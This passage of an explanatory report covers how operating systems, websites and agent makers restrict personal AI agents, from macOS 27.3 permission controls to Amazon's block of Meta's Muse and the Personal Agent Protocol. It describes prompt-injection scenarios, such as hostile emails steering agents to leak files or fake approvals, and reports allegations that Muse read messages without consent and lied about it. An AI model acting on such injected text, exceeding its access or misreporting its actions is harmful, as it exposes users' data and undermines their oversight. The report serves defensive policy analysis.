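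Agent makers are better placed to supply a model that resists prompt injection and a second model to review its actions. Both cost money to develop and run. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it stopped charging most individual subscribers for the reviewer's extra computation. That would be harder for a project that relies on donations. An open project can still connect to another company's reviewer, as OpenClaw does with Codex, but it then depends on that company's judgement about what to block.

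Any open project could ship the narrower protections now. It could keep passwords away from the model, restrict whom the agent may write to, and ask the user only before the agent sends data off the machine or permanently deletes something. Asking less often might also get better answers. Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans, compared with 3% of its individual requests, although many of the rejected plans were probably poor rather than dangerous.

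## What Apple, Microsoft and Google have built into their operating systems

An operating system vendor can limit agents even when their users never change a setting, which OpenClaw's maintainers have so far declined to do. Apple, Microsoft and Google have all added controls for agents since late 2025, but Apple's most important one was still in testing in early December 2026.

### The Muse messages dispute

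Apple acted after a complaint about Meta's agent, Muse. In late September 2026 the journalist Jason Aten wrote in Inc. that Muse had read and uploaded his private messages, although he had never asked it to. The story spread quickly, and AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) accused Muse of stealing messages even when users had told it not to.

A Mac keeps text messages in a database that apps can't open without Full Disk Access. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, said Muse also needs its own Messages Connector, a setting inside the agent, to be turned on. Aten wrote that he had explicitly declined to connect Messages but later found the connector on in Muse's settings.

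The order of events is unclear. In a follow-up article, Aten seemed to say that he had turned Full Disk Access on and then off again, and that Muse could still read his messages. Heer points out that this could indicate a security flaw in macOS, but he found Aten's description confusing. So did Jeff Johnson, a Mac developer, who tried to reproduce the problem and concluded that Aten must have granted Full Disk Access at some point. Turning off a permission doesn't delete data that an app has already uploaded, which might explain why Muse still seemed to have the contents of his messages.

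If Johnson is right, macOS probably worked as designed, and the disagreement is over whether Aten switched the connector on without realising or Muse ignored his choice. TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer's private messages without permission* adds the charge that Muse lied about what it was doing. Lying would be a serious fault in a product, but Muse's account is poor evidence of what happened, because a language model's explanation of its own behaviour is not a log of what it did.

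Meta's own staff later had a similar surprise. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, relays an employee's report that Muse had reminded her, on her personal phone, to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but not from software that can read it on either one.

### Apple's notice of October 2

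On October 2 Apple told developers that some of them were using Full Disk Access in ways that could expose users' files, mail, messages and browsing history without their full understanding. It added that a messaging app's data includes messages from other people, who never consented to the access. Apple promised new controls that would require "very explicit user action" to grant such access, and said the risk would grow as agents became more capable. Heer thinks the notice was very clearly a response to Aten's complaint.

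The notice came within days, and a working version followed about six weeks later. After the Path affair, Apple had taken seven months to introduce its contacts prompt. As with that prompt, users lost little under the new controls, because Apple kept Full Disk Access available.

Mac users did not know that in October. Apple said the permission exists to let backup apps work. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple Announces Plan to Impose New Full Disk Access Controls*, called this "nonsense" and listed the apps on his own laptop that had the permission. Only a handful were backup apps. The others included launchers, an RSS reader, a football game and Apple's own Pixelmator Pro. He agreed that agents were a real danger but worried that Apple was preparing to reserve the permission for backups. Heer questioned Apple's concern for the people at the other end of a conversation, since iCloud backups by default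 include message histories that Apple can decrypt.

Apple had already tightened a related rule in macOS 27 itself. Apps keep much of their data in "containers", private folders that belong to one developer. Earlier versions of macOS asked the user for permission when one developer's app tried to open another's container. According to the release notes quoted in *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking*, the system now refuses without asking, and users who want to allow access have to do so in the settings. Apps from the same developer can still share data. The new default is stronger than a prompt because it also protects users who would have clicked "Allow".

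### Granting Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3

Apple released the promised controls to developers on November 16, in the second test version of macOS 27.3. Apple's *If an app asks for Full Disk Access*, a guide for users, and Tsai (2026), in *Full Disk Access in macOS 27.3*, a Mac developer's account of trying them, describe the new procedure:

1. The user opens the privacy settings, clicks a plus button under Full Disk Access and finds the app on the disk. Earlier versions usually listed the app already, with a switch next to it.
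2. macOS offers two buttons. The default, "Choose Folders", limits the app to protected folders that the user selects. The other is "Bypass System Protections".
3. A user who chooses to bypass them must click a red OK button for each of three things the app will be able to do: read, change, delete and export all data; view hidden and recently deleted photos; and browse websites as the user.
4. Only then can the user click "Turn On Full Disk Access", enter a password and confirm the change.

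The warnings continue afterwards, with a red stop sign next to the app in the settings and a list in the menu bar of the apps that have the permission.

The third confirmation may surprise people who don't know that their disk also holds the browser tokens that keep them logged in to their accounts. A program that can copy these tokens may be able to enter the accounts without a password, so an agent with Full Disk Access could reach them as well as the files on the machine.

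### Control over other apps

Besides reading files, an agent can get at data by operating Mail or a browser the way a person would. In macOS 27.2, a single switch covered this second kind of access. Hackett (2026), in *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls*, quotes Apple's description of what the switch allowed, which included sending email, recording the screen and monitoring the keyboard.

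macOS 27.3 divides that switch in two. Accessibility is for assistive technology such as screen readers. Everything else that controls apps, agents included, needs a permission with the ungainly name System & App Protection Override. Here too the user can pick individual apps, and can set each one to "Ask First" or "At Any Time". Bypassing the protections altogether takes five confirmations instead of three, the additional two being control of the whole Mac and monitoring of everything the user does.

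These choices would have different effects on an agent that has to move Thursday's meeting.

| What the user grants | What the agent can do about the meeting | What a hostile email could still make it do |
|---|---|---|
| One folder of work documents | Nothing, unless it also logs in to the mail and calendar services directly | Leak or delete the files in that folder |
| Control of Mail and Calendar, "Ask First" | Everything, once the user lets it control each app | Search the mailbox and write to strangers, if the user lets it control Mail |
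| Control of Mail and Calendar, "At Any Time" | Everything | The same, without asking |
| Full override | Everything | Read the user's text messages, record keystrokes and operate any other app |

The second row is the most useful new option because it lets users choose which apps an agent can control, so they can keep it out of Messages if it doesn't need access. But each permission still covers the whole app. A user who approves control of Mail can't limit it to a particular email, and the agent can also reach every password-reset link stored there.

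The division also confused at least one expert. Tsai (2026), in *System & App Protection Override*, expected one setting for reading data and another for controlling apps, but the Accessibility pane still described apps as able to control others "as if they were you". The full override also seemed to him to grant Full Disk Access. It apparently didn't, although an app with the override could reach some of the same data by operating other apps.

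### Exemptions and old grants

Two groups, neither of which includes agents, can avoid the new procedure. Developers of disk backup apps and assistive technology can apply to Apple for an entitlement, a special approval attached to the app, which lets their new users see the same simple choice as before. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* that apps Apple already knows keep the old behaviour for now without an entitlement.

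Apple also left every existing permission in force. Anyone who gave Muse Full Disk Access before the update won't be asked about it again. This spares people from reapproving dozens of utilities, but it leaves out the users whose misunderstanding prompted the change.

A similar gap affects agents that run from the command line, as OpenClaw can. macOS generally gives a program started from Terminal, its command-line app, the same permissions as Terminal. Many technical users, including Heer, have given Terminal Full Disk Access. Any agent they later start there could read the whole disk without any of the red buttons appearing.

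Most Mac owners did not yet have the new controls in early December. Apple released a third public test version on December 1, and AppleInsider expected the finished update later that month (*iOS 27.3 public beta 3 is available*, 2026). On December 7 Apple gave developers a release candidate, which becomes the final version if no more bugs turn up, according to MacRumors (*macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Release Candidate Now Available for Developers*, 2026). So there is no evidence yet of what ordinary people choose when shown the two buttons.

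### Windows: a separate account for the agent

In late 2025, Microsoft gave Windows 11 testers a feature called the agent workspace, in which an agent runs in its own session, under its own Windows account, while the user does something else. Windows uses accounts to decide which files a program may open, so a separate account lets it give the agent different file permissions from the user's.

Microsoft's documentation warned that hostile text in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware. It also said agents could access six of the user's folders, including Desktop, Documents and Pictures. Critics asked why anyone would want this. Microsoft then required each agent to ask for access to the folders, and let the user answer "always", "every time" or "never". The answer applies to all six folders, so a user can't share Documents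 but withhold Pictures, and Apple's version is better on this point.

The whole feature was off by default at that stage. Only an administrator could turn it on, and doing so turned it on for everyone who used the computer.

The workspace restricts only agents built to use it. A program installed on Windows in the ordinary way runs under the user's own account and can usually open their documents without asking permission, so OpenClaw installed that way would never trigger the folder prompt. In February 2026, Microsoft announced plans for phone-style consent prompts for Windows apps in general, including for access to files. These would be closer to what macOS has done for years, and they would apply to an agent whether or not its developer had cooperated.

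### Execution Containers and the administrator's blocklist

Microsoft's Execution Containers, which became generally available in October 2026, are sandboxes for agents. Each has a policy that limits which files the agent can use, which programs it can run and what it can reach over the network. Like the Nvidia sandbox that Pirch and colleagues tested, they will probably protect the computer much better than the mailbox, because an agent that arranges meetings still needs access to the mail service.

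The containers could still matter a great deal to open projects. Nanobot's developers left their sandbox off by default because it worked only on Linux, and a sandbox from Microsoft partly removes that obstacle. But a container confines only what somebody starts inside it, so whether a home user's agent is confined by default depends on whether its maker chose to use one.

Employers have more power. In November 2026 Microsoft introduced tools that let administrators find and block about 60 kinds of agent running on their organisation's computers. This is the closest any of the three vendors has come to excluding agents outright, though employers decide whether to block them. Microsoft probably introduced the tools because staff install agents on their own and give them access to company mail.

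Open agents are hard to cover with a list of known products, because OpenClaw alone has dozens of derivatives and anyone can make another under a new name. Microsoft's kill bits for ActiveX had a similar limitation. The tools should work well against an employee who installed a popular agent without thinking, and less well against one who is trying to hide it. They don't help people at home, who have no administrator.

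### Android: agents that ask other apps

Google had less access to restrict, because Android has always kept each app's private data separate and has no general permission like Full Disk Access that would let an agent read another app's messages from storage. The iPhone is similar. An agent on a phone can therefore do very little until the vendor gives it a way into other apps. Google has been building two ways to do this.

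The first is called AppFunctions. The developer of a calendar app, for example, declares what the app can do, such as creating an event, and what information each function needs. An agent can call only these functions. The second is for apps whose developers have declared no functions. The agent reads the app's screens and taps on them itself. Google previewed this in February 2026 on a few phone models, with its Gemini assistant ordering food and rides. The user could watch and take over at any point, and Google designed Gemini to alert the user before a purchase.

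AppFunctions comes closer than anything in macOS to the narrow access needed for the meeting. A calendar app could offer a function that reveals whether Friday afternoon is free but not who else the user is seeing. The app's developer decides whether to offer such a function, so every app developer sets norms in a small way. Screen control has no such limits, since an agent that can operate a mail app can read whatever the app displays.

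Android 17 adds a dashboard for agents. If people use it as they use Android's existing privacy dashboard, it will mainly help those who already suspect a problem. A record can show that an agent opened the mail app at three in the morning, but the user sees it only after the agent has sent the email.

Android's accessibility service, which lets screen readers see and operate other apps, is the most powerful of the older routes open to agents. Malware has abused it for years. In Android 17, an optional strict mode called Advanced Protection blocks it for apps that are not accessibility tools. Apple and Google have much the same exemption for assistive technology, with good reason, since blind users can't do without it. The exemption also gives agent developers a motive to present their products as assistive, so each company has to judge which claims are real.

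### The vendor's own assistant

Apple's Siri doesn't go through the red buttons. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better Than I Feared*, has some sympathy for the argument that this is convenient for Apple. He writes that Siri can reach about as much as an app with Full Disk Access but doesn't appear in the list of apps with that permission. Heer notes that in macOS 27 Siri has access to apps by default and users must exclude any they don't want it to reach, whereas they have to grant access to Muse or Codex.

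The timing strengthens the objection. The update that makes access harder for rival agents also lets Siri do more across Apple's apps and lets developers create actions for it, according to MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026). Heer suspects Siri was poor for a decade partly because nobody else could offer a replacement with the same access.

Heer himself outlines a reasonable answer for Apple. Apple made the operating system, so its customers already trust it with everything on the machine, and they have accepted its licence and privacy policy. They would learn nothing new from a warning that Apple's own software might read their Mac's files. Viticci adds that Apple is entitled to design its warnings as it likes, and that rivals still have the permission.

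That answer addresses the danger of a dishonest developer, but it works much less well for prompt injection, where a hostile email can misdirect an honest developer's agent. Researchers got Gemini to delete a calendar event even though Google ran both the assistant and the calendar. If Siri reads strangers' messages and can act in other apps, its users face some of the same risk as users of any other agent. Apple may have limited that risk by restricting what Siri can do, but that would be a reason to offer rivals the same restricted actions, and it doesn't explain why only rivals need a warning.

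Google's advantage has been larger in one respect. In Android 16, only privileged system apps could hold the permission to call other apps' functions, so users could not grant it to an independent agent even if they wanted to. This put competitors at a greater disadvantage than an inconvenient permission would have. The EU's order on Android targets advantages of this kind.

### An app can't name the folder it needs

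Developers' main complaint about macOS 27.3, as Tsai explains it, is that an app can't tell the system which folders it needs or find out afterwards which ones it got. The app has to show its own instructions and send the user to the settings. Choosing a few folders, the safer option, therefore takes more steps than granting access to everything used to take.

A well-behaved agent would be better off if it could request one folder and explain why. Jason Anthony Guy, whom Tsai quotes, thinks Apple may yet require a short statement of purpose, as it does for other permissions. Kevin Grant, another developer, doubts that many apps will handle every combination of folders a user might pick, or that users will understand their choices. Tsai would also like a read-only option, which would suit an agent that only needs to look things up and would protect the user's files from deletion, though not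 from leaks.

Apple doesn't let agents ask for folders directly, and there is a case for this. If they could, some would repeatedly ask for all of them, and users would get used to agreeing. Making the user start from a blank choice avoids this. But Apple also advises users to check the app's setup instructions to find out which folders it needs, so the app's maker, whose access the procedure is supposed to limit, tells the user how much to allow. A maker that wants access to everything can tell people to click "Bypass System Protections" and then OK three times.

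Some of the trouble is that macOS's permission lists are unreliable. Tsai regularly hears from customers whose apps don't appear in them, and in the worst cases the customers have had to reinstall macOS. These people may well give an app the widest access available to make it work.

### Whether the warnings inform anyone

Anthropic's paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, which is good reason to doubt that a red button makes people think. Heer, whom Tsai quotes, gives the example of Unclack, a small app that mutes the microphone while its user types. It has to monitor the keyboard, as a password thief would, and macOS can't easily tell the two apart. If harmless utilities produce the same frightening screens as an agent that requires access to everything, users learn that the screens don't mean much.

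Apple's procedure should be less likely than the testers' prompts to make clicking a habit, because users see it once per app rather than once per action. More importantly, the default doesn't depend on users reading the prompt. Someone who presses the highlighted button without thinking still has to pick a folder, and the agent can then open only that folder. This is probably the best feature of the design, and Apple could have had most of its benefit without the red buttons.

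The menu bar indicator is harder to justify. macOS 27.3 shows it whenever one app controls another, and one tester quoted by Pogorelec found it "super annoying" for apps that already had permission, such as window managers. Within a day, 9to5Mac had published a command that hides it. An indicator that is nearly always on does little to show whether anything unusual is happening, and the users most able to notice a problem are also the most likely to turn the indicator off.

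Peter Steinberger, who started OpenClaw, objected to all of it. He wrote that people had asked Apple for fewer alerts so that agents could work without "constant babysitting", and that Apple had responded with scary new ones. He had a Mac with no data to protect and still couldn't leave an agent on it to build apps unattended. His complaint is fair for that machine, but macOS can't detect whether a disk holds private data, and an exemption for users who say theirs doesn't would be easy to abuse.

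### Critics who changed their minds

Several people who had feared the October notice approved of the controls that arrived in November. Viticci, who had thought Apple might abolish Full Disk Access, called the new version better than the old one. He predicted that it might even help rival agents if companies such as Meta and OpenAI agree to support limited access, because people who don't trust them with a whole disk may trust them with one folder. Voorhees (2026), in *Apple’s Second 27.3 Developer Beta Adds Face Unlock for iPhone Duo*, hadn't yet tried the controls but thought they sounded reasonable. The Apple commentator John Gruber, also quoted by Tsai, concluded that they gave users more control over their Macs.

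Their relief is good evidence that Apple's change barely hinders experienced users, but weak evidence that it protects anyone else, because all three were judging mainly whether they could still do what they did before. Viticci says cheerfully that power users will click through the "scare sheets", though the screens are meant for other people, who don't write reviews of test versions.

### Agents out of the vendor's reach

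An agent can avoid these controls by running elsewhere. Muse does most of its work on Meta's servers and needs Full Disk Access only for data stored on the Mac, such as the message database. If the user connects a Gmail account instead, macOS doesn't control that access. Apple's new steps might push agents toward online accounts, since connecting one takes fewer clicks than the nine or ten needed in the settings. A user who gives up on Full Disk Access and connects a whole mailbox is not obviously safer.

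Some people keep a spare computer for their agent. This isolation is crude but effective, because the agent can have every permission on a machine that contains nothing private. It doesn't protect accounts that the machine is signed in to. An agent on an otherwise empty Mac can still forward its user's mail if it has access to the account, and the user's messages will also be on the disk if they signed in to iCloud and let Messages synchronise.

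Linux has no single vendor that could impose a procedure like Apple's. Its kernel contains the features that many agent sandboxes rely on, but distributions, and ultimately users, decide whether to use them. Someone who finds macOS too restrictive can put OpenClaw on a cheap Linux machine in an afternoon. Few ordinary customers will do that, so Apple and Microsoft can still set the device rules for most people who run an agent on their own computer.

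## Websites and agent makers as a fourth source of rules

Websites and agent makers can set rules for agents without owning an operating system. Apple has little control over an agent that runs in Meta's data centre, but the agent still has to use shops, banks and mail services to get anything done, and each of those services can refuse it. The company that makes the agent decides which actions it can take without asking its user.

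### Amazon blocks Muse

Amazon began blocking Meta's Muse assistant from its online shop on the evening of September 20, 2026, twelve days after Muse launched. *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the shop from Muse entirely, and that Meta declined. People who sent Muse to Amazon then saw a notice that an unauthorised agent was violating conditions they had agreed to as customers.

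*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports Amazon's complaints that Meta never told it Muse would use the shop, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing, and that Muse appears to capture and store customers' credentials. The company also alleges that Muse scrapes account data and bypasses the personalised parts of Amazon's pages.

Meta could meet the demand for disclosure with very little technical work. Every browser already sends a line of text naming itself, and Amazon's terms require agents to add a similar snippet, as Deutscher (2026) explains in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse agent from shopping on users’ behalf*. A shop has good reason to want this, because a visitor who signs in from an unfamiliar computer and starts reading the purchase history could be the customer's agent or a thief with the customer's password.

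Meta said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment details, because they go into secure storage that the agent uses without reading. Amazon's claim and Meta's can both be true, since a password can be hidden from the language model and still be stored on Meta's servers. Deutscher adds that Meta could in theory access the data in a customer's Muse, and that the company is testing a version that would make this impossible.

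Amazon says less about the customer's choice. Its spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is slightly off, because a delivery app sells the restaurant's food to the public, while Muse signs in to an account that the customer already has. Amazon was on the other side of this argument in early 2026, when small retailers complained that its "Buy for Me" feature, which buys from other companies' websites, had listed their products without asking. Amazon answered that they could opt out.

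### Safety or advertising

Amazon has a commercial motive for blocking outside agents. PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit* describes an advertising business that depends on people seeing ads while they browse. Those ads bring in about a tenth of Amazon's revenue, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), but they are of little use on an agent sent to buy a particular kettle. The analyst Eric Seufert, quoted in PPC Land's *Amazon blocks AI bots from major tech companies amid commerce battle*, argued that retailers want to control the customer relationship and make money from their own data, and that outside agents threaten both.

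Amazon's treatment of agents that identify themselves helps separate the motives. Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025) reported that in November 2025 Amazon added a rule against "ChatGPT-User", which ChatGPT uses to fetch live information. Amazon could single it out because it gives its name. TechSpot writes that Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI. So disclosure doesn't seem to be enough to get in, and Amazon asked Meta to leave rather than add a label.

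Amazon's block therefore seems to serve both safety and its own business, though not equally. Requiring agents to identify themselves is a reasonable safety norm, and Amazon is one of the few companies that could enforce it. Refusing them access mostly protects Amazon's business. It also undermines the identification rule, because an agent maker that expects a label to get its product blocked has an incentive to leave the label off.

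Google's rules for programs that read Gmail are a clearer example of a website setting a safety norm. Since 2019, a company whose servers handle Gmail users' messages has had to pass Google's review and a regular outside security assessment. Any company that meets the conditions can have access. But Google exempts software for personal use, so someone who connects OpenClaw to their own mailbox with their own developer key can avoid the assessment. Gmail was also able to make bulk senders authenticate their mail because they needed to reach its users. Amazon has similar leverage over shopping agents, but one difference is that Gmail delivered mail from senders who complied.

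### Amazon against Perplexity

Amazon had already tried to exclude an agent through the courts. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional assistant that can shop for its user. In a letter of October 31, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025), Amazon told Perplexity to stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome and to identify the agent openly. It sued a few days later under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, which forbids accessing a computer without authorisation.

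Amazon had a strong precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the court held that a site can revoke an outside company's access even if users have willingly shared their passwords with that company. In March 2026 a trial judge followed this reasoning and barred Comet's agent from Amazon accounts. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the judge thought the user's permission could not replace Amazon's.

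The Ninth Circuit lifted that injunction on August 4. Its decision depended on whether Perplexity or the user "accesses" Amazon's computers, which in turn depends on how Comet is built. In an agentic browser, the ordinary browser engine on the user's machine still connects to the website, while the language model usually runs on the provider's server, according to Educated Guesswork, a technical blog. Comet's assistant takes screenshots of the page, sends them to Perplexity and gets back instructions on where to click. Because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon directly, the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon with the help of a tool and that Perplexity was unlikely to have broken the law.

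Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Appeals Court Agrees with EFF that Building a Web Browser Doesn’t Violate*, Crocker (2026) welcomed this as a commonsense reading. The court also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals merely for using such a browser. But it limited the decision to this law and these facts. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that a different design might lead to a different result, and that Amazon can still enforce its terms of service.

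A website can win a contract claim even when its hacking claim fails. LinkedIn lost an appeal under the same hacking law to hiQ, a company that copied public profiles. LinkedIn then won its claim that hiQ had breached its user agreement, and hiQ accepted a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages.

Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to reconsider, and the court refused on September 10. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion as saying that an injunction "would impair consumer choice". On September 21, the day after Muse's users began seeing the notice, Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from Perplexity's own servers contradicted, and relies more on contract. The case is still undecided. Since the August ruling depended on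 how Comet works, new evidence about that could weaken the ruling.

Muse would probably get less help from the ruling than Comet did. It works from a computer in Meta's data centre, so Meta's machine contacts the shop, which makes its case closer to *Power Ventures*. Dots have the same legal problem. OpenClaw is in a better position than either when it runs on a user's own laptop. That is awkward for safety, because the law then gives the most protection to the agent with the weakest default settings.

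In comments published with *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026), the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now sue customers who send an agent to its site. He sees no easy answer. If contracts can bar any kind of visit, people may break them without knowing it, but if site owners can't refuse unwanted software, they can't defend their sites against attacks. He also expects site owners to claim more than they need.

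### How an agent can prove whose it is

The name in a web request doesn't prove who sent it, as Comet's resemblance to Chrome showed. The Internet Engineering Task Force has a working group on a stronger method called Web Bot Auth. The agent's operator signs each request and the website checks the signature, much as with DKIM for email. The signature shows which operator sent the request, but not whether a particular customer asked for it.

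The Personal Agent Protocol, or "Poppy", covers the customer's side. Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer service agents, announced it on October 6, 2026. *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026) lists Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart as the other developers. According to the project's website, *Personal Agent Protocol*, companies currently face an all-or-nothing choice. They can refuse an agent completely or let it in under the customer's own login, with all the customer's powers.

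Suppose Thursday's meeting has moved to Friday and the user needs to change a hotel booking too. Following the four steps that poppy.md's *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), an independent tracker, draws from the first draft, it would go roughly like this:

1. The agent fetches a file called poppy.json from a standard place on the hotel's website. The file lists the ways to sign in and the routes the hotel offers, such as web pages, a programming interface or the hotel's own agent.
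2. As a guest, without signing in, the agent checks whether there is a room on Friday.
3. To change the booking it needs the account, so the user signs in on the hotel's own page. This uses OAuth, a common standard in which the hotel gives the agent a token and the agent never handles the password. The draft also allows sign-in with credentials already set up with the agent.
4. The user chooses whether the agent may only read the account or also make changes, and the hotel checks the token on each later request.

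The hotel can now tell the agent's requests from the user's, cancel the token without locking the user out, and set its own limits. In an example on the project's website, a hotel lets any agent search for rooms, shows reservations after the user signs in, and takes a booking only with the user's approval.

The user's choice is much cruder. If a mail service adopted these two levels, an agent allowed to make changes could answer the colleague about Friday. But unless the service added its own limits, a hostile email could also cause the agent to write to strangers.

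### Six weeks from announcement to version 1.0

The first draft of the specification came out on October 9, and version 1.0 followed by mid-November, according to *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. By then the protocol had more than 100 design partners, Shopify was publishing a Poppy file for every shop it hosts, and Muse looked for one first on every site it visited. This is very fast compared with DMARC, which took twelve years to get from its authors to enforcement by Gmail.

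Some of the adoption is less useful than it sounds. On November 17 the forum's author checked three Shopify shops and the financial company Mercury and found files written for version 0.4, which does not work with 1.0, so an agent that supports only the new version could not have used any of them. Four sites is a small sample, but Shopify generates its files automatically, so many more sites may well have had the same problem.

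The partner list is also weak evidence of commitment, because joining takes little effort. In *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, Dina (2026) points out that Stripe and Shopify already take part in a rival protocol run by Visa. Stripe has also written a shopping protocol with OpenAI, and Shopify one with Google. These protocols overlap, but they don't all prove the same thing.

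| Method | What the company can check | What it still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| A name in each request | What the agent calls itself | Whether the name is true |
| Web Bot Auth | Which operator signed the request | Whether a customer asked for it |
| Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 | That the user signed in and allowed reading or changes | Whether the user approved this particular change |
| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | That the user signed for a particular purchase | Whether the user read what they signed |

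A site could combine them, for example by using Web Bot Auth to recognise Meta's servers and Poppy to recognise the customer.

Amazon was not among the launch partners, and the protocol doesn't require any company to let agents in, since "blocked" is one of the levels it offers. But it makes it easier to admit them, because a company no longer has to choose between refusing an agent and giving it the whole account. Shopify may be an early sign of this. Seufert had once named it alongside Amazon as a company that blocked agents to keep control of how people find products.

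Neely expects power to come less from the standard itself than from decisions made around it, such as which permissions the system recommends. Most customers will accept those recommendations, so whoever chooses them sets the norm in practice. He also asks who governs the protocol, and whether an agent without certification could still reach a business. The second question matters a lot for OpenClaw's users. A volunteer could implement the public specification, but a shop that opens its accounts only to Muse and a few other well-known agents would still shut these users out.

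### Standards that began at Anthropic

Agent makers have also written the formats that connect agents to tools. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024. Before it, every agent needed custom code for every service. With MCP, a calendar company can write one "server", a program that lists tools for tasks such as creating an event. Any agent that supports the protocol can then call those tools.

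When an MCP server is on the internet and requires a login, authorisation also uses OAuth. The agent's first request fails, and the server's reply identifies the login service to use. The user signs in there and sees which permissions, or "scopes", the agent is requesting. The login service then issues a token that the agent sends with every request. The token specifies the server it is for, and other servers must reject it, so a malicious server can't use a token it receives to get into the user's calendar.

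The service decides how narrow the scopes are. Google Calendar, for example, has a scope that shows only when a user is free or busy, which is nearly all an agent needs to answer the question about Friday. MCP can pass such a limit along but can't create one. Authorisation is also optional in the protocol, and servers on the user's machine usually get their credentials from that machine's settings. The specification recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, and it states that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

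Agent Skills is a standard format for the packages that ClawHub distributes. Anthropic introduced it in October 2025 and opened it to other companies that December. A skill is a folder containing a text file. The agent first reads only a name and a short description, then loads the full instructions if they seem relevant to the task. OpenAI and Microsoft have adopted the format in their programming tools, and OpenClaw's skills are compatible with it.

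The skill format does almost nothing for safety. It doesn't require a signature or a list of what the skill may access. An optional field lets the author name tools that the agent may use without asking permission, which removes a check if the agent honours it. A malicious skill can follow the format, so registries and agent makers still have to vet skills.

### Who votes in the Agentic AI Foundation

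In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts many open-source projects. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for instructions to coding agents, and the payments company Block contributed an agent, goose.

The foundation's governing board controls the budget and decides which projects to accept. As is usual at the Linux Foundation, each company in the most expensive membership tier appoints a director, and the cheaper tiers share a few seats. At launch, the top tier consisted of Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon was suing an agent maker while its membership fees helped fund the standards that agents use.

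Each project's maintainers make its technical decisions. MCP reserves no seats for companies, and people take part as individuals. But at the handover, its lead maintainers, who had created the protocol at Anthropic, could veto decisions.

Anthropic employees wrote MCP and Agent Skills to make the company's product more useful, and large companies now fund most of the work, so calling it grassroots would be a stretch. But anyone can copy the specifications or propose a change, and volunteer projects can use them without permission. That openness makes it harder for Anthropic to turn MCP against its rivals, though it doesn't give ordinary users a vote. Companies draw on volunteer projects too, as Steinberger's move from OpenClaw to OpenAI shows. The closest of the earlier cases is DMARC, which companies designed for their own needs and then made available to everyone.

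### Asking before buying or sending

Agent makers have most influence over what their product does when the user changes nothing. Meta's Muse asks before purchases and emails by default, and a second agent, Sentinel, reviews sensitive actions. When Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome, launched in August 2025, it had to ask before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Users also give it permission site by site, and Anthropic blocked it from some categories of site, such as financial services. OpenAI's July 2025 agent asked before purchases and required the user to watch while it worked on email.

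OpenAI requires the user's approval when a dot signs in to a website. This approval is much broader than approval of a single purchase, because it can cover everything the dot does on the site until the session expires, unless another check interrupts it.

Three competing companies arrived at much the same rule, though no law or standards body required it. They have good reason to, because a customer whose agent buys the wrong flight will blame the agent's maker, and asking the user takes little effort. The makers are also converging on keeping passwords away from the model. Since July 2026, Claude has been able to enter a user's passwords without seeing them, if the user allows it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Claude can now enter all your passwords for you*).

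These are defaults, which their makers can relax at any time. Anthropic has already replaced most approval prompts in Claude Code with a reviewing model, after finding that people approved nearly everything. The maker of a personal agent that asks ten times a day could easily do the same. The dispute over Muse and a journalist's text messages shows that users may not know which of an agent's settings are on.

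A company that receives an order can't easily tell whether anyone asked the user. The hotel in the example accepts a booking only with the user's approval, but if the agent's software collects that approval, the hotel has to trust the software, and a hijacked agent might report an approval that never happened. The hotel could ask the user on its own page, but that would make using an agent less convenient. The Personal Agent Protocol's developers plan signed approvals and payments tied to them, but both were still on the roadmap when version 1.0 came out.

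## What regulators have done about personal agents

Agent makers can relax their own defaults at any time, but not their legal obligations. Legislators had other products in mind when they wrote most of the laws that now apply to personal agents, and much of what governments have published specifically about agents is advice.

| Measure | Binding? | Whom it binds | Norm it touches |
|---|---|---|---|
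| EU order on Android, July 2026 | Yes, though Google has appealed | Google | Access to the device |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, in stages to December 2027 | Yes | Companies that sell software or devices in the EU, with lighter duties for open-source stewards | Access to the device, through secure defaults |
| China's restrictions, March 2026 | Yes | State bodies and banks | Access to the device, at work |
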